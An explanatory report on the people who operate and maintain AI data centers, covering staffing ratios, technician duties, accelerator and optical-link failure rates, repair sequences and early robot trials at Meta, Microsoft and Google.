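# Human labor required to run and maintain AI data centers

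## The people who run an AI data center

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds the computers on which companies train AI models and run them for users. A large one uses as much electricity as a city, turns nearly all of it into heat, and contains so many parts that some are always failing. Software now handles much of the daily operation, but people still do most of the physical work, including swapping failed parts, cleaning and replacing cables, servicing pumps and generators, unloading trucks, and guarding the gates.

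The size of this workforce matters to the towns that host the sites and to operators who struggle to fill vacancies. It also matters for AI safety because it bears on whether AI systems could keep their own hardware running if people stopped doing the work.

Who employs the workers depends on who owns the building. A hyperscale data center is a very large one built and run by or for one big computing company, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta. In a colocation data center, the owner supplies the building, power, cooling and security, and tenants put their own computers in rented space. The tenants have their own staff to look after those computers, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 study by JLARC, the audit commission of Virginia's legislature.

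### Electricity in, heat out, data through

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns, has the usual layout at a very large scale. The research group Epoch AI tracks such sites through satellite images and company filings. Its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the eight buildings have 103 megawatts (MW) each for their computers, or 824 MW in all. For comparison, JLARC estimates that a Virginia town of 10,000 people uses about 10 MW.

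Electricity reaches a site like this over high-voltage lines and enters a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. It then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery system that supplies power after a grid failure until the generators start. Most data centers keep diesel generators for backup, but Abilene has a gas turbine plant, according to Oracle (2025). Cables and metal bars then take the power to the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. AI servers differ from other servers in having accelerators, chips such as GPUs that do most of the AI computation. In the newest designs, the whole cabinet is one machine. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, connects 72 GPUs in one rack.

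All that power becomes heat. Many data centers still remove it by blowing cold air through the racks, but the densest AI racks give off too much heat for air alone, so pumps push liquid past the chips. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) circulates the liquid through the racks and passes its heat to the building's water loop, and chillers outside release the heat into the air. The loop at Abilene is closed, and Oracle expects each building to need only about 12,625 gallons of water a year to maintain the system.

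Data enters and leaves the data center through fiber-optic cables. Inside, every server connects to switches, and the switches connect to one another. Copper cable works for links of a few meters. Longer links use glass fiber with a transceiver at each end, a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. A single fiber carries about 100 gigabits per second, so an 800-gigabit link needs eight of them in one cable, according to *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (2024), by Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues at Microsoft Research. The paper is also one of the clearest accounts of how repair work reaches a technician.

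### Who does what

Server technicians look after the computers and the network, while facilities staff look after power, cooling and the building. According to *More than servers* (2026), a job guide from Equinix, one of the largest colocation companies, its facilities engineers maintain electrical, mechanical and plumbing systems, perform inspections and safety checks, and respond to alarms from the building management system, the software that monitors the building's equipment. Logistics workers receive, store and track equipment, and guards are on duty day and night.

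When Oracle began hiring for Abilene, DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, counted at least 35 openings for technicians and several more for night technicians, along with three site leads and a physical security manager. Oracle wanted applicants who would live within 50 miles of the site.

JLARC found that about half of the full-time workers in a typical data center building are contractors, including electricians, pipefitters and security personnel. Manufacturers of chillers, generators and servers also send field engineers for warranty repairs and jobs that need special tools or training. These engineers are usually not included in a site's headcount, even though some equipment cannot go back into service without them.

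Other workers never need to come to the data center. Remote operators watch alarms from a control room that may serve many sites, and software engineers can log in from anywhere. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, divides permanent data center jobs into those that people must do on site, such as operations, maintenance and security, and those they can do elsewhere.

Much of the facilities work is walking around and checking for problems. Hindustan Times' *What it’s like to work in one of America’s data centers* (2026) follows James Waddy, a lead engineer who oversees dozens of others and checks for burning smells and bird damage on his rounds. He works at a Digital Realty colocation site in Ashburn, Virginia, and walks about 30,000 steps a day, according to Wallstreetcn's *年薪6.6万美元起，我在数据中心当“AI保姆”*. He goes through the air-handling rooms and server halls, then up to the condensers on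 the roof, touching pipes and listening for odd noises to catch faults before the sensors do. The building also has cots and showers for staff who have to stay through extreme weather.

### A technician's shift

*Data Center Operations Technician* (2026), a job advertisement for a site in Atlanta, gives a fair picture of the computer side. SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, posted it in August 2026. The technician diagnoses and repairs servers, swaps network equipment, and finds and fixes faults in fiber links. When new machines arrive, the technician moves the racks into place, cables them, powers them up and hands them to the team that assigns them to users. The technician also counts spare parts, returns broken ones to the vendor and decommissions old hardware. Applicants must be able to lift 75 pounds and work both day and night shifts. SpaceXAI holds the technician responsible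 for the average time it takes to detect a fault and the average time it takes to repair one.

Most of this work arrives as tickets, which are work orders, usually written by software, that specify what a technician should repair and where. Some requests come from people. A tenant's engineer in another city may understand a fault better than the on-site staff but need them to move a cable or press a power button. The staff do this on the engineer's instructions, a service the industry calls remote hands.

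SpaceXAI also asks for strong skills in Linux, the operating system that most servers run, and for written records of procedures. So part of the job is computer work, which a company could automate without building a robot.

### What software does with nobody present

Machines are best at finding faults. Hong and colleagues report that Microsoft's cloud services already detect hardware failures well and generate the tickets automatically. Software also handles many faults without a ticket. A management chip inside a server lets a program or a remote operator switch the machine off and on again. Cluster managers, such as the open-source program Kubernetes, restart crashed programs, and when a whole machine stops responding, they restart its work on a healthy one. A large AI training job saves its progress at intervals so that after a failure it can resume from the last saved point on other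 hardware.

Someone still has to go to the rack to repair the broken part. Hong and colleagues note that in most data centers people make nearly all physical repairs by hand. A restart takes minutes, while an urgent repair takes hours and an ordinary one takes days from ticket to finish.

Operators are more cautious about handing facilities work to AI. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that they trust AI most with low-risk uses, such as analyzing sensor data and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. The Uptime Institute certifies data centers and has surveyed their operators every year for 16 years.

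### How many people a site needs

Headcounts are scarce, and companies tend to publish forecasts instead. The table compares an official estimate for Virginia with company figures for two large AI campuses, Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. For Fairwater, the headcount comes from Microsoft (2026), the number of construction workers from Microsoft's *Made in Wisconsin*, and the power figure from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Each ratio is the number of workers divided by megawatts.

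| Place | Permanent workers | Power | Workers per MW | Construction workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, whole state | Over 8,000 (estimate, fiscal year 2023) | About 5,050 MW, including cooling | 1.6 | About 1,500 per building at the peak |
| Fairwater, first facility | Nearly 550 (June 2026) | 369 MW, computers only | 1.5 | Over 3,000 on peak days |
| Abilene with a planned 600 MW expansion | Nearly 1,700 (forecast, September 2025) | About 1,420 MW, mostly computers only | 1.2 | Over 6,400 a day |

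A rule of thumb of one to two permanent workers per megawatt fits all three rows, but the rows don't all measure megawatts the same way. Virginia's figure includes the power used for cooling, while Epoch AI counts only the power that goes to the computers. Power usage effectiveness is a site's total power divided by the power its computers use. Donnellan and colleagues write that new data centers routinely reach 1.3 or better. At 1.3, Fairwater would draw about 480 MW in total, and its ratio would drop to about 1.1 workers per megawatt.

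The Fairwater number deserves the most weight because it counts people already working at an AI site. It probably includes contractors, since Microsoft (2025) had projected about 500 "full-time employees and contractors" for the same facility. The Abilene number is much less certain. The developers had guaranteed the city at least 57 jobs, and the local development corporation expected 100 from the first phase (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Construction Owners, a trade outlet, later gave about 300 permanent jobs for the finished facility, which would be fewer than 0.4 per megawatt. Oracle's forecast of 1,700 also covered an expansion that Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* now lists as Microsoft's, so it no longer describes one customer's workforce. Even so, an Oracle executive wrote in March 2026 that the company's AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people each as operations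 grow, though the article gives no count for any single site (Pitcock, 2026, *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*).

Some of this spread comes from what each party counts. A guarantee to a city is the minimum a developer must deliver, while a company seeking local support has reason to include everyone who might one day work there. Customers' staff also make the count less clear. Wallstreetcn reports that up to 120 people may be at the Ashburn site at once, but only about 50 are regular staff. The others include contract guards and people sent by the tenants.

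Building a data center takes far more labor than running one. Nearly 10,000 construction workers contributed to the first Fairwater facility over two years, about 18 for every permanent worker there now. JLARC's economists attributed 59,000 jobs a year in Virginia to construction, including jobs at suppliers and in local services, and 15,000 to operations. Once open, data centers have few workers for their size. A typical Virginia data center of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, or one per 5,000 square feet, while some distribution centers have one per 650.

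The number of workers per megawatt of computing also seems to fall as a campus grows. A gatehouse or control room can serve two buildings almost as easily as one. Microsoft expects around 800 employees in Mount Pleasant once its second facility is running, an increase of only about 250. If that facility matches the first in power, the two together would need about 1.1 workers per megawatt.

### The arithmetic of a round-the-clock post

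A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so keeping one post filled at all times takes 168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people, before allowing for leave and training. If each employee spends five weeks a year on holiday or sick leave and another two in training, 45 working weeks remain, or 1,800 hours. Covering all 8,760 hours in a year then takes 8,760 ÷ 1,800, or about 4.9 people, so each round-the-clock post needs about five employees.

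A data center staffed around the clock has 168 hours a week to cover, whether it uses twelve-hour shifts or the eight- to ten-hour shifts that most operators reported in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Staffing and Hiring Survey Findings* (2025).

A site that keeps one server technician, two facilities engineers and two guards present at every hour needs about 25 employees to fill those five posts, not counting the people who install new racks or order parts. At a 10 MW site, that minimum is 2.5 workers per megawatt. At an 800 MW campus it would be negligible, although a campus that size would need many more posts. The fixed cost of a night crew is therefore highest per megawatt at small sites, which is one reason some companies have tried to run data centers with no staff normally present.

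By the same calculation, if all of Fairwater's 550 workers filled round-the-clock posts, about 110 would be on site at any moment. The number at night is probably lower, since managers can schedule deliveries, installation and planned maintenance for the day.

### Too few people to hire

In the 2026 Uptime survey, 53% of operators reported difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs, up from 46% in 2025, which Donnellan and colleagues call a statistically significant increase. They attribute the shortage to growing demand and the retirement of experienced staff, and say large AI facilities make it worse because they need more people and different skills. Operators most often named skills gaps in electrical work and in junior and mid-level operations (38% each), followed by operations management (35%) and mechanical work (34%). The share naming electrical work has grown fastest,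 from 25% in 2023, as companies build and start up gigawatts of new electrical equipment in places already short of electricians.

The survey covers data centers of every kind, and three-quarters of the respondents had no rack drawing 30 kilowatts or more. Its results are therefore better evidence about the labor market in which AI companies compete than about conditions inside their own buildings. Other evidence from the United States is consistent with the survey. *US data center firms are struggling to fill technician vacancies* (Hale, 2026) reported in December that employers had been advertising half of the jobs for more than a month.

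Operators also have trouble keeping staff. In 2026, 28% said that competitors had hired away some of their people, and 10% had lost workers to other industries. Junior and mid-level operations staff leave most often. In Uptime Institute's 2025 staffing survey, 57% of operators put them among the roles with the highest turnover. Most of the vendors and consultants who answered a question for Uptime's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025) said that staff shortages at their customers' data centers had delayed or disrupted their own business.

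### Levels of automation

Operators have reason to automate repairs because labor is scarce and repairs are slow. Hong and colleagues adapted the scale used for self-driving vehicles to describe how far a data center has automated its repairs, using five levels. The examples below concern the transceiver at the end of a fiber link, which technicians often fix by reseating it (pulling it out of its socket and pushing it back in).

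| Level | Who does the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Technicians do every task by hand | A technician reseats a transceiver |
| 1: operator assistance | A technician operates a device that helps with the task | A technician plugs a transceiver and its cable into a machine that cleans both |
| 2: partial automation | A machine does a specialized task while a person supervises or steers it remotely | A robot arm reseats a transceiver while a technician watches |
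| 3: high automation | Machines do a whole job from start to finish with limited supervision | Robots unplug, clean, inspect and refit a transceiver, and call a person if it fails inspection |
| 4: full automation | Machines make every repair in the data center without supervision | Hypothetical: a server hall with no room for people, where robots replace anything that breaks |

In 2024 the Microsoft group placed its prototype robots between levels 2 and 3 and thought a fully self-maintaining data center was many years away. The group expected level 2 to be harder to reach than the later levels. A building can be at several levels at once if, for example, a machine cleans its fiber connectors but technicians change its power supplies by hand.

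At Level 4, Hong and colleagues still allow for people who oversee the work from elsewhere on the grounds but have no need to enter the server halls. The scale grades only repair, so a data center could reach the top level and still employ guards at the gate and a crew to unload the trucks.

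## Finding and replacing failed servers

When a GPU stops responding in the middle of a large training job, software usually takes the server out of the job, restarts it, tests it and works out which part is probably broken before a technician gets the ticket. The table covers such a failure from the first alarm until the server is back in use. Its labels reflect practice at the largest operators.

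| Step | Automation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Automatic for most faults | Monitoring software picks up an error code or notices that a GPU has gone missing |
| Move the work | Automatic | The job restarts from its last saved point on a spare server |
| Reset or restart | Automatic | Software resets the GPU or reboots the server |
| Test and diagnose | Partly automatic | Tests run for hours and software names the likely culprit, but experts take over stubborn cases |
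| Write the ticket | Automatic | Software tells a technician which part to repair and where |
| Find and open the server | Manual | A technician walks to the rack and pulls the server out |
| Reseat or swap the part | Manual, with robots on trial | The technician pushes the part back in or fits a new one |
| Reconnect the server | Manual, with robots on trial | The technician plugs the cables back in and restores power |
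| Test it again | Automatic | The server returns to work if it passes and goes back to diagnosis if it fails |

### Before a technician arrives

In most large training jobs the GPUs work in sync, so one failure can leave thousands of others idle. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, therefore checks its servers constantly. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), these checks detect a lost GPU within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30. Without them, the training software would wait about 10 minutes before timing out.

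Some faults produce no error message. A chip may run slowly or return wrong numbers. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 38,236 failures with an explicit signal and 5,948 without one, so roughly one in seven gave no signal (*The Ghost in the Datacenter*, 2026). These are the cases that still take up engineers' time. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. Meta has better tools for jobs that freeze. When its engineers planted about 1,500 faults in test jobs, software identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

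The next task is to get the job running again without the broken server. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes this on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in South Korea in late 2025. The training job used 60 of the cluster's 63 servers, leaving three spare. When the job failed, software retried it about every 11 minutes. A third of these series of retries got the job running again, compared with one in eight manual recoveries, and the median downtime was 1.9 hours instead of 3.3. The comparison is rough because there were only 12 series. Automatic retries kept failing whenever fewer than 60 healthy servers were available, so technicians have only until the spares run out to repair broken servers.

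Meta's newer training software makes each failure less disruptive, though just as many servers break. It divides the GPUs into groups, and a failure stops only the group with the broken server. In a trial with 98,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues cut the stall after a failure from 10 minutes to 3.

Many faults don't require a technician. Nvidia's driver reports GPU errors as numeric codes, and Lablup lists the remedy for each code that appeared on its cluster. Software can fix an invalid memory access by restarting the program, a failed link between GPUs by resetting the GPU, and a GPU that has dropped off the server's internal connection by rebooting the server. A GPU also has spare rows of memory cells to replace defective ones, but once permanent defects have used up eight spares in one bank of memory, a technician has to replace the GPU.

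*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) reports that in a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, 46% of maintenance tickets concerned software, 41% hardware and 13% the building or its environment. Abnormal temperatures in the eight hours before failure gave warning of some GPU faults.

### Working out which part is broken

A server that still fails after a restart needs a diagnosis, which is difficult because a modern AI server has over 100 replaceable parts. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz et al., 2026) describes Google's process. Monitoring software takes the machine offline, and a series of stress tests, often lasting many hours, determines whether it is healthy. If it isn't, an AI model uses the test results to identify the parts most likely to be at fault.

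The model uses a map of how the parts connect. If several connected GPUs show the same symptom, the cause is probably something they share. A symptom on only one GPU could come from a cable, a port or the GPU itself. The model estimates how likely each part is to be faulty, and how likely the machine is to pass its next test after each possible repair. It also accounts for what technicians have already tried.

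Google previously diagnosed faulty parts with hand-written rules, which engineers had to rewrite for every new type of machine. Over six months in more than 50 clusters, the model found over 95% of the faulty parts, and over 95% of the parts it flagged were faulty. Compared with the rules, it cut downtime by 18.3% on GPU machines and 16.1% on machines with TPUs, Google's own accelerators. A correct diagnosis also saves a technician from replacing parts that work.

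Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, has a similar division of labor. According to *Aurora* (2025), its software runs diagnostics, tries repairs that don't require new parts, and opens and manages tickets for other repairs. Policies based on repeated faults, or "strikes", determine when a component needs attention.

### At the rack

The technician finds the rack and slot on the ticket, disconnects any cables in the way and slides the server out. Google's technicians can often fix the fault by reseating a single component, according to Wen and colleagues. If this doesn't work, they may replace the component. Then they reconnect the machine and the tests start again. A machine that fails the tests goes through another round, and after a set number of rounds it goes to expert technicians, who diagnose it by hand. The hardest cases involve several faults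 at once, such as a power problem that also disrupts a network switch.

A few servers cause a large share of the problems. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times that operators or software kept a server out of a job. One server had three GPU failures in 40 days. On the phone maker Vivo's cluster of several thousand GPUs, machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again even after a repair, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), so Vivo leaves them out of its large training jobs. A technician may therefore visit fewer machines than a count of failures suggests, but spend longer on each.

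### How often accelerators fail

The best-known record of AI hardware failures comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the job stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, the memory attached to the GPUs caused 72, and software bugs caused 54. Network switches and cables accounted for another 35, and unplanned maintenance of servers for 32. In all, Meta attributed about 78% to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. (The paper puts the share for faulty GPUs at 30.1%, a number that others have repeated, but 148 out of 419 is 35%.)

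Software almost always got the training job running again, and only three of the failures needed significant manual intervention. That count doesn't include technicians' work on the servers removed from the job.

Faulty GPUs and GPU memory together interrupted the Llama 3 job 220 times. At that rate, there would be about 1,490 such failures a year, equal to 9% of the number of GPUs. Later data suggest that Meta has reduced its interruption rate. Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers a day on the 32,000-GPU job, compared with about 3.8 on the Llama 3 job, at eight GPUs per server. GPU memory caused the most interruptions on the later job, at 23%, while faulty GPU processors fell from first place to fourth, at 7%. Salpekar and colleagues credit Meta's fixes for particular faults and its policy of quickly isolating malfunctioning GPUs.

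The failure rate on the newer job, measured the same way as the 9%, is about 3% a year. The true drop may be smaller, because Meta now puts some GPU errors in a separate category for devices on the server's internal connections. Counting that whole category, which also includes storage drives, would raise the rate to 5%.

There is much less public data on Nvidia's newer B200. Lablup recorded 17 failures of all kinds in 55 days, 10 of which involved GPUs or the links between GPUs. That is a yearly rate of 13% of the GPUs, but with only 10 events, the real rate could easily be half or nearly double that. At least one GPU had to be replaced after its server stopped detecting it. If it was the only one, the replacement rate was a little over 1% a year, about a tenth of the failure rate.

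Researchers disagree about which part of a GPU is least reliable. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, an academic supercomputer with several generations of Nvidia GPUs. GPU memory on Delta went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware, but at Meta memory was the largest single cause of interruptions. Meta's log contains only faults that stopped a job, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a technician can't replace the memory separately, because the manufacturer builds it into the same package as the GPU.

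New hardware fails more often than hardware that has been running for a while. Vivo cut its daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring faults. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of newly introduced accelerators where 86.3% were available in the first month and 98.3% in the last, as automated recovery improved. Google tests and repairs every new machine before it does any work for users. A site that keeps adding equipment will therefore always have some machines in this early period and need more technicians than the failure rate of its older machines would suggest.

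### How much work the failures make

A site with 100,000 accelerators and the 9% annual failure rate from Llama 3 would have 9,000 failures a year, or about 25 a day. If each one took a technician two hours, the work would total 18,000 hours a year, enough for 10 full-time employees who each work 1,800 hours. The two-hour figure is an assumption and covers only hands-on work, not the time a machine spends waiting or being tested.

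The table uses the same two-hour figure with different failure rates. It scales each record to 100,000 accelerators, assuming eight accelerators per server where the source counts servers.

| Failure rate | Failures a day | Technician hours a day | Full-time employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and GPU memory faults on Meta's newer job (3.2% a year) | 9 | 17 | 4 |
| The same faults on Llama 3 (9% a year) | 25 | 49 | 10 |
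| All interruptions on Meta's newer job | 29 | 58 | 12 |
| All failures on Lablup's cluster | 61 | 123 | 25 |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes | 80 | 160 | 32 |

The last three rows overestimate physical work because they include software bugs and faults that a restart fixes. Hardware accounted for 41% of ByteDance's tickets. If only that share of failures needs a technician, the 80 failures in the bottom row become 33 repairs, and the number of employees falls from 32 to 13. Longer repairs would require more employees. If all 80 failures needed a visit and each repair took four hours, they would occupy 65 people.

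Meta's two failure rates are hard to reconcile. At the 32,000-GPU job's rate, 100,000 GPUs would have 29 failures a day, but Salpekar and colleagues report 80. Failures may rise faster than the number of GPUs, as Aurora's designers report for very large machines. The bigger job may also have used newer equipment or had more faults in the network between buildings.

IBM's failure rates widen the range further. The company has had 2% to 5% of its hardware fail each month, and many of the failures needed a repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). The example site would have 8 to 21 failures a day if this rate is per server, or 66 to 164 if it is per accelerator.

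Even by the higher estimates, most of a site's workers do something other than repair failed accelerators. Meta reported in 2025 that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs uses about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them would need roughly 194 MW. By the rule of thumb of one to two workers per megawatt, the site would have about 190 to 390 permanent workers. Repairing failed accelerators would occupy 10 of them in the basic example, so a robot that could replace every broken GPU would leave most of the jobs in place. The example leaves out storage, most network faults and the installation of new racks, which technicians also handle.

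### When the whole rack is one machine

An ordinary AI server holds eight GPUs in one chassis, which a technician can remove without disturbing the servers above and below. Rack-scale systems connect far more GPUs. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 uses trays, which are flat, removable units that slide into the rack. It has 18 compute trays with four GPUs each and nine switch trays that connect all 72 GPUs, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026).

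The amount of computing a repair interrupts depends on which tray is removed. Taking out a compute tray removes four GPUs. Taking out a switch tray reduces all 72 GPUs' bandwidth to one another by a ninth, because each switch tray holds two of the rack's 18 switch chips and every GPU has one link to each chip. An operator may therefore prefer to stop work on the whole rack before removing a switch tray.

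Because of this, a slow repair can leave many GPUs idle. Suppose the example site has 25 failures a day and each takes a day to fix. If only the affected compute tray is out of use, about 100 GPUs are idle at any time, or 0.1% of the site. If the whole rack has to stop, 1,800 are idle, or 1.8%, and this rises to 5.4% if each repair takes three days. Operators can cover such losses with spare capacity, and *Story of Two GPUs* estimates that large systems need 5% to 20% extra to cope with GPU failures. Some operators go further and leave broken hardware in place.

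To remove a tray from a liquid-cooled rack, a technician has to disconnect the coolant as well as the power and data, then check for drips and make sure that everything seals again afterward. Meta told the OCP APAC Summit (2025), a conference on open hardware designs, that liquid cooling in its Blackwell racks complicates leak detection, reliability and safety. Meta's design has a separate controller in the rack to manage the cooling equipment.

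Workers have to move whole racks when they install or retire them, though not when they replace a GPU. Loaded racks built to two common open standards can weigh 1,400 and 1,500 kilograms, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. Google has said that its GPU racks are much heavier than many traditional cloud racks and create new safety concerns for staff.

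Nvidia is trying to make compute trays easier to service. In January 2026 it presented its Vera Rubin generation, whose trays have no internal cables, and said that assembly and servicing would be up to 18 times faster than with Blackwell. Nvidia's figure is a best case and combines assembly with servicing, but if it applied in full to a two-hour repair, the hands-on work would take less than seven minutes. The technician would still have to reach the rack, and the tests before and after the repair can take many hours. Removing cables and hoses from the tray should also help robots, since flexible parts are among the hardest for them to handle.

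### Meta's robot trials

The most detailed public account of robots working on servers is a WIRED investigation of Meta, based on interviews with current and former workers and summarized in TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). Some of Meta's robots already do routine work, but those that handle servers and cables are still being tested.

Since June 2025, Meta has been testing two robots from the startup Watney Robotics at its campus in Altoona, Iowa. The two-armed robots swap network cables, but they are slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta is also testing a Kinova Gen3 robot arm to switch servers off and on, which matters when a server has frozen so badly that its management chip doesn't respond. A simpler device, a mechanical finger, presses the power button of a Mac Mini on command.

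Robots from ABB are learning to reseat components at the Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio. Each has four wheels and an arm with six joints, according to Techstrong IT, and TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* compares their build to a scissor lift. Reseating is a good first job for a robot because it fixes many faults and needs no spare part. The robot still has to find the right component among many similar ones, grip it without damaging it and push it in firmly enough.

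The robots in regular use have easier jobs. They save people from heavy lifting and counting equipment, but they don't repair anything. In 2023, Meta first showed a motorized cart from Jtec that moves fully loaded racks. Other robots travel the aisles to track inventory. Meta already uses some of its earlier robots at sites in Iowa and Virginia, according to TechRadar.

All these machines still need human help. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and with cables on the floor. Meta is also testing them for fault inspection, but their grayscale cameras can't tell a red indicator light from a green one, so people still have to do some of the checks. Workers complain about how long the robots spend charging. People also have to open doors for some robots or guide them between buildings, according to the technology site tbreak.

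Robots are most limited on the newest hardware. Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems, so it is automating work on older, simpler equipment while filling its new buildings with racks the robots can't yet service. Meta also says it has to deal with five or six different hardware models a year, each of which may put the parts in different places.

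Some press reports have claimed a larger effect on jobs than the evidence supports. One Meta worker told WIRED that a successful cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80% of the workload in some roles, but the robot doesn't yet work well enough, and Techstrong IT notes that the figure is not an official Meta projection. TechRadar nevertheless ran a headline about robots replacing up to 80% of human workload. A Meta spokesperson responded that the country has a shortage of skilled workers and that the company needs "more workers, not fewer". The worker and the spokesperson could both be right, since a company building data centers this quickly could automate much of a technician's job and still hire more technicians.

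Eric Xu, a senior manager in Meta's robotics group, told a conference in 2025 that the company's long-term goals include robots for incident response, environmental monitoring and preventive maintenance. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that there had been many pilots and demonstrations "but no provable working solution".

The trials in Iowa and Ohio are at level 2 (partial automation) on the Microsoft researchers' scale. The robots' low speed may not matter much, because ordinary repairs already take days. A robot that needs an hour for a 20-minute job could still return a server to work sooner if it started right away, even at night. But the robot saves no labor as long as a technician has to stand next to it.

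### Robots at other companies

In a 2024 keynote at the Open Compute Project's annual summit, Google vice president Partha Ranganathan played a video of Google's large robots moving through a data center and handling hard drives and other equipment. Data Center Frontier's *OCP 2024 Spotlight* (2024) reports that Google was working with Microsoft and Meta to identify jobs that robots could take over. Ranganathan's examples included moving racks and materials, monitoring, and repair. The video shows that Google had such robots in a data center, but not how many it had or how often people had to step in.

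Microsoft Research has begun with the network, where its robots handle transceivers and cables and clean optical fiber. Servers are harder for robots to work on because their parts vary widely in size, position and the force needed to handle them. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) says robots could swap server components more easily in racks designed for robots than in older or mixed ones. It expects basic manual tasks to move from remote control toward partial autonomy within two to four years.

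Robots also break down. Watney, whose machines Meta is testing in Iowa, has advertised for technicians with at least two years of electromechanical experience to build and maintain its data center robots. The advertisement sets a goal of 100% uptime and describes a career path from technician to deployment manager.

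## Repairing cables and optical links

Training a large model requires a fast path between any two of the accelerators it uses, so an AI data center has more network links than accelerators. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each with an 800-gigabit-per-second network card. Every card connects to a first layer of switches, which connects to a second layer with the same total capacity. The cluster therefore has two 800-gigabit links per GPU, or 200,000 in all. If every link is optical, it needs 400,000 transceivers, one at each end of each link. A conventional network with three layers of switches needs 50% more transceivers per GPU.

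*OMRC* (2026) notes that a failed link can stall a training job just as a failed GPU can. According to *SHIFT* (2025), Alibaba attributes 15.8% of its training failures to the network (9.1% to network cards and 6.7% to optics). Microsoft Azure puts the network's share at 8.3% in clusters that use InfiniBand, a type of high-speed network. The share in Meta's Llama 3 job was close to that.

### Why links fail on and off

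A transceiver is roughly the size of a pack of chewing gum. One end slides into a socket on a switch or network card, where gold contacts carry the electrical signal. The fiber cable plugs into the other end, next to a pull tab that technicians use to remove the transceiver. Some cables contain a single fiber and end in a small plug called an LC connector. Faster links often need an MPO connector, which holds eight or more fibers side by side.

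Light passes from one fiber to the next through a glass core thinner than a human hair, so a speck of dirt on the end of the fiber can block part of the signal. Temperature, humidity and vibration can affect whether the dirt blocks enough light to disrupt the link. The link may work normally for hours, lose data for a few seconds and then recover, which engineers call flapping. Corrosion on the gold contacts can also cause a poor connection.

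New sites are especially prone to these faults. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz et al., 2026) reports that workers have to connect hundreds of thousands of fragile optical cables before a large cluster can start, and that a non-negligible share of them malfunction. Construction dust on the connectors can make links repeatedly drop and reconnect, corrupt data or fail to connect. Operators switch off the faulty links to keep them from slowing the rest of the cluster.

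Flaps are much more common than permanent failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reproduces a 2025 industry slide with assumed rates of one flap per 300,000 transceiver-hours and one permanent failure per 10 million. At those rates, the 400,000 transceivers in the example would have 32 flaps and about one permanent failure a day. If each event needed a two-hour visit, as in the earlier estimate for servers, the work would require about 13 full-time employees.

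The slide is a projection, and the true number of visits is probably lower because many flaps clear up without a repair. In Alibaba's records, which are a better guide to how often links fail in practice, 0.057% of the links between a server's network card and the first switch failed each month. At that rate, 100,000 such links would have 57 failures a month, or about two a day. The count leaves out the links between switches, and a technician may have to visit the same link several times.

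### The repair sequence

Microsoft's technicians try the easiest repair first and move on to harder ones if the fault returns. The table lists the steps in the order given in Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* and shows Microsoft's progress in automating each one with robots.

| Step | What the technician does | Where Microsoft's robots stop |
|---|---|---|
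| 1. Reseat the transceiver | Pulls it out, waits a few seconds and pushes it back in | A robot did this in 25 of 30 trials on a test switch |
| 2. Clean and inspect | Cleans each fiber end and the inside of the transceiver, then inspects both | A machine does this but calls a person if a part doesn't pass inspection |
| 3. Replace the transceiver | Fits a new one, cleaning the connection again | Robots have inserted transceivers in demonstrations, but carrying spares was still only a plan in 2024 |
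| 4. Lay a new cable | Runs new fiber through the trunks beside and above the racks | The 2024 prototypes don't attempt it |
| 5. Replace the network card, line card or switch | Swaps the equipment at the end of the link | The 2024 prototypes don't attempt it |

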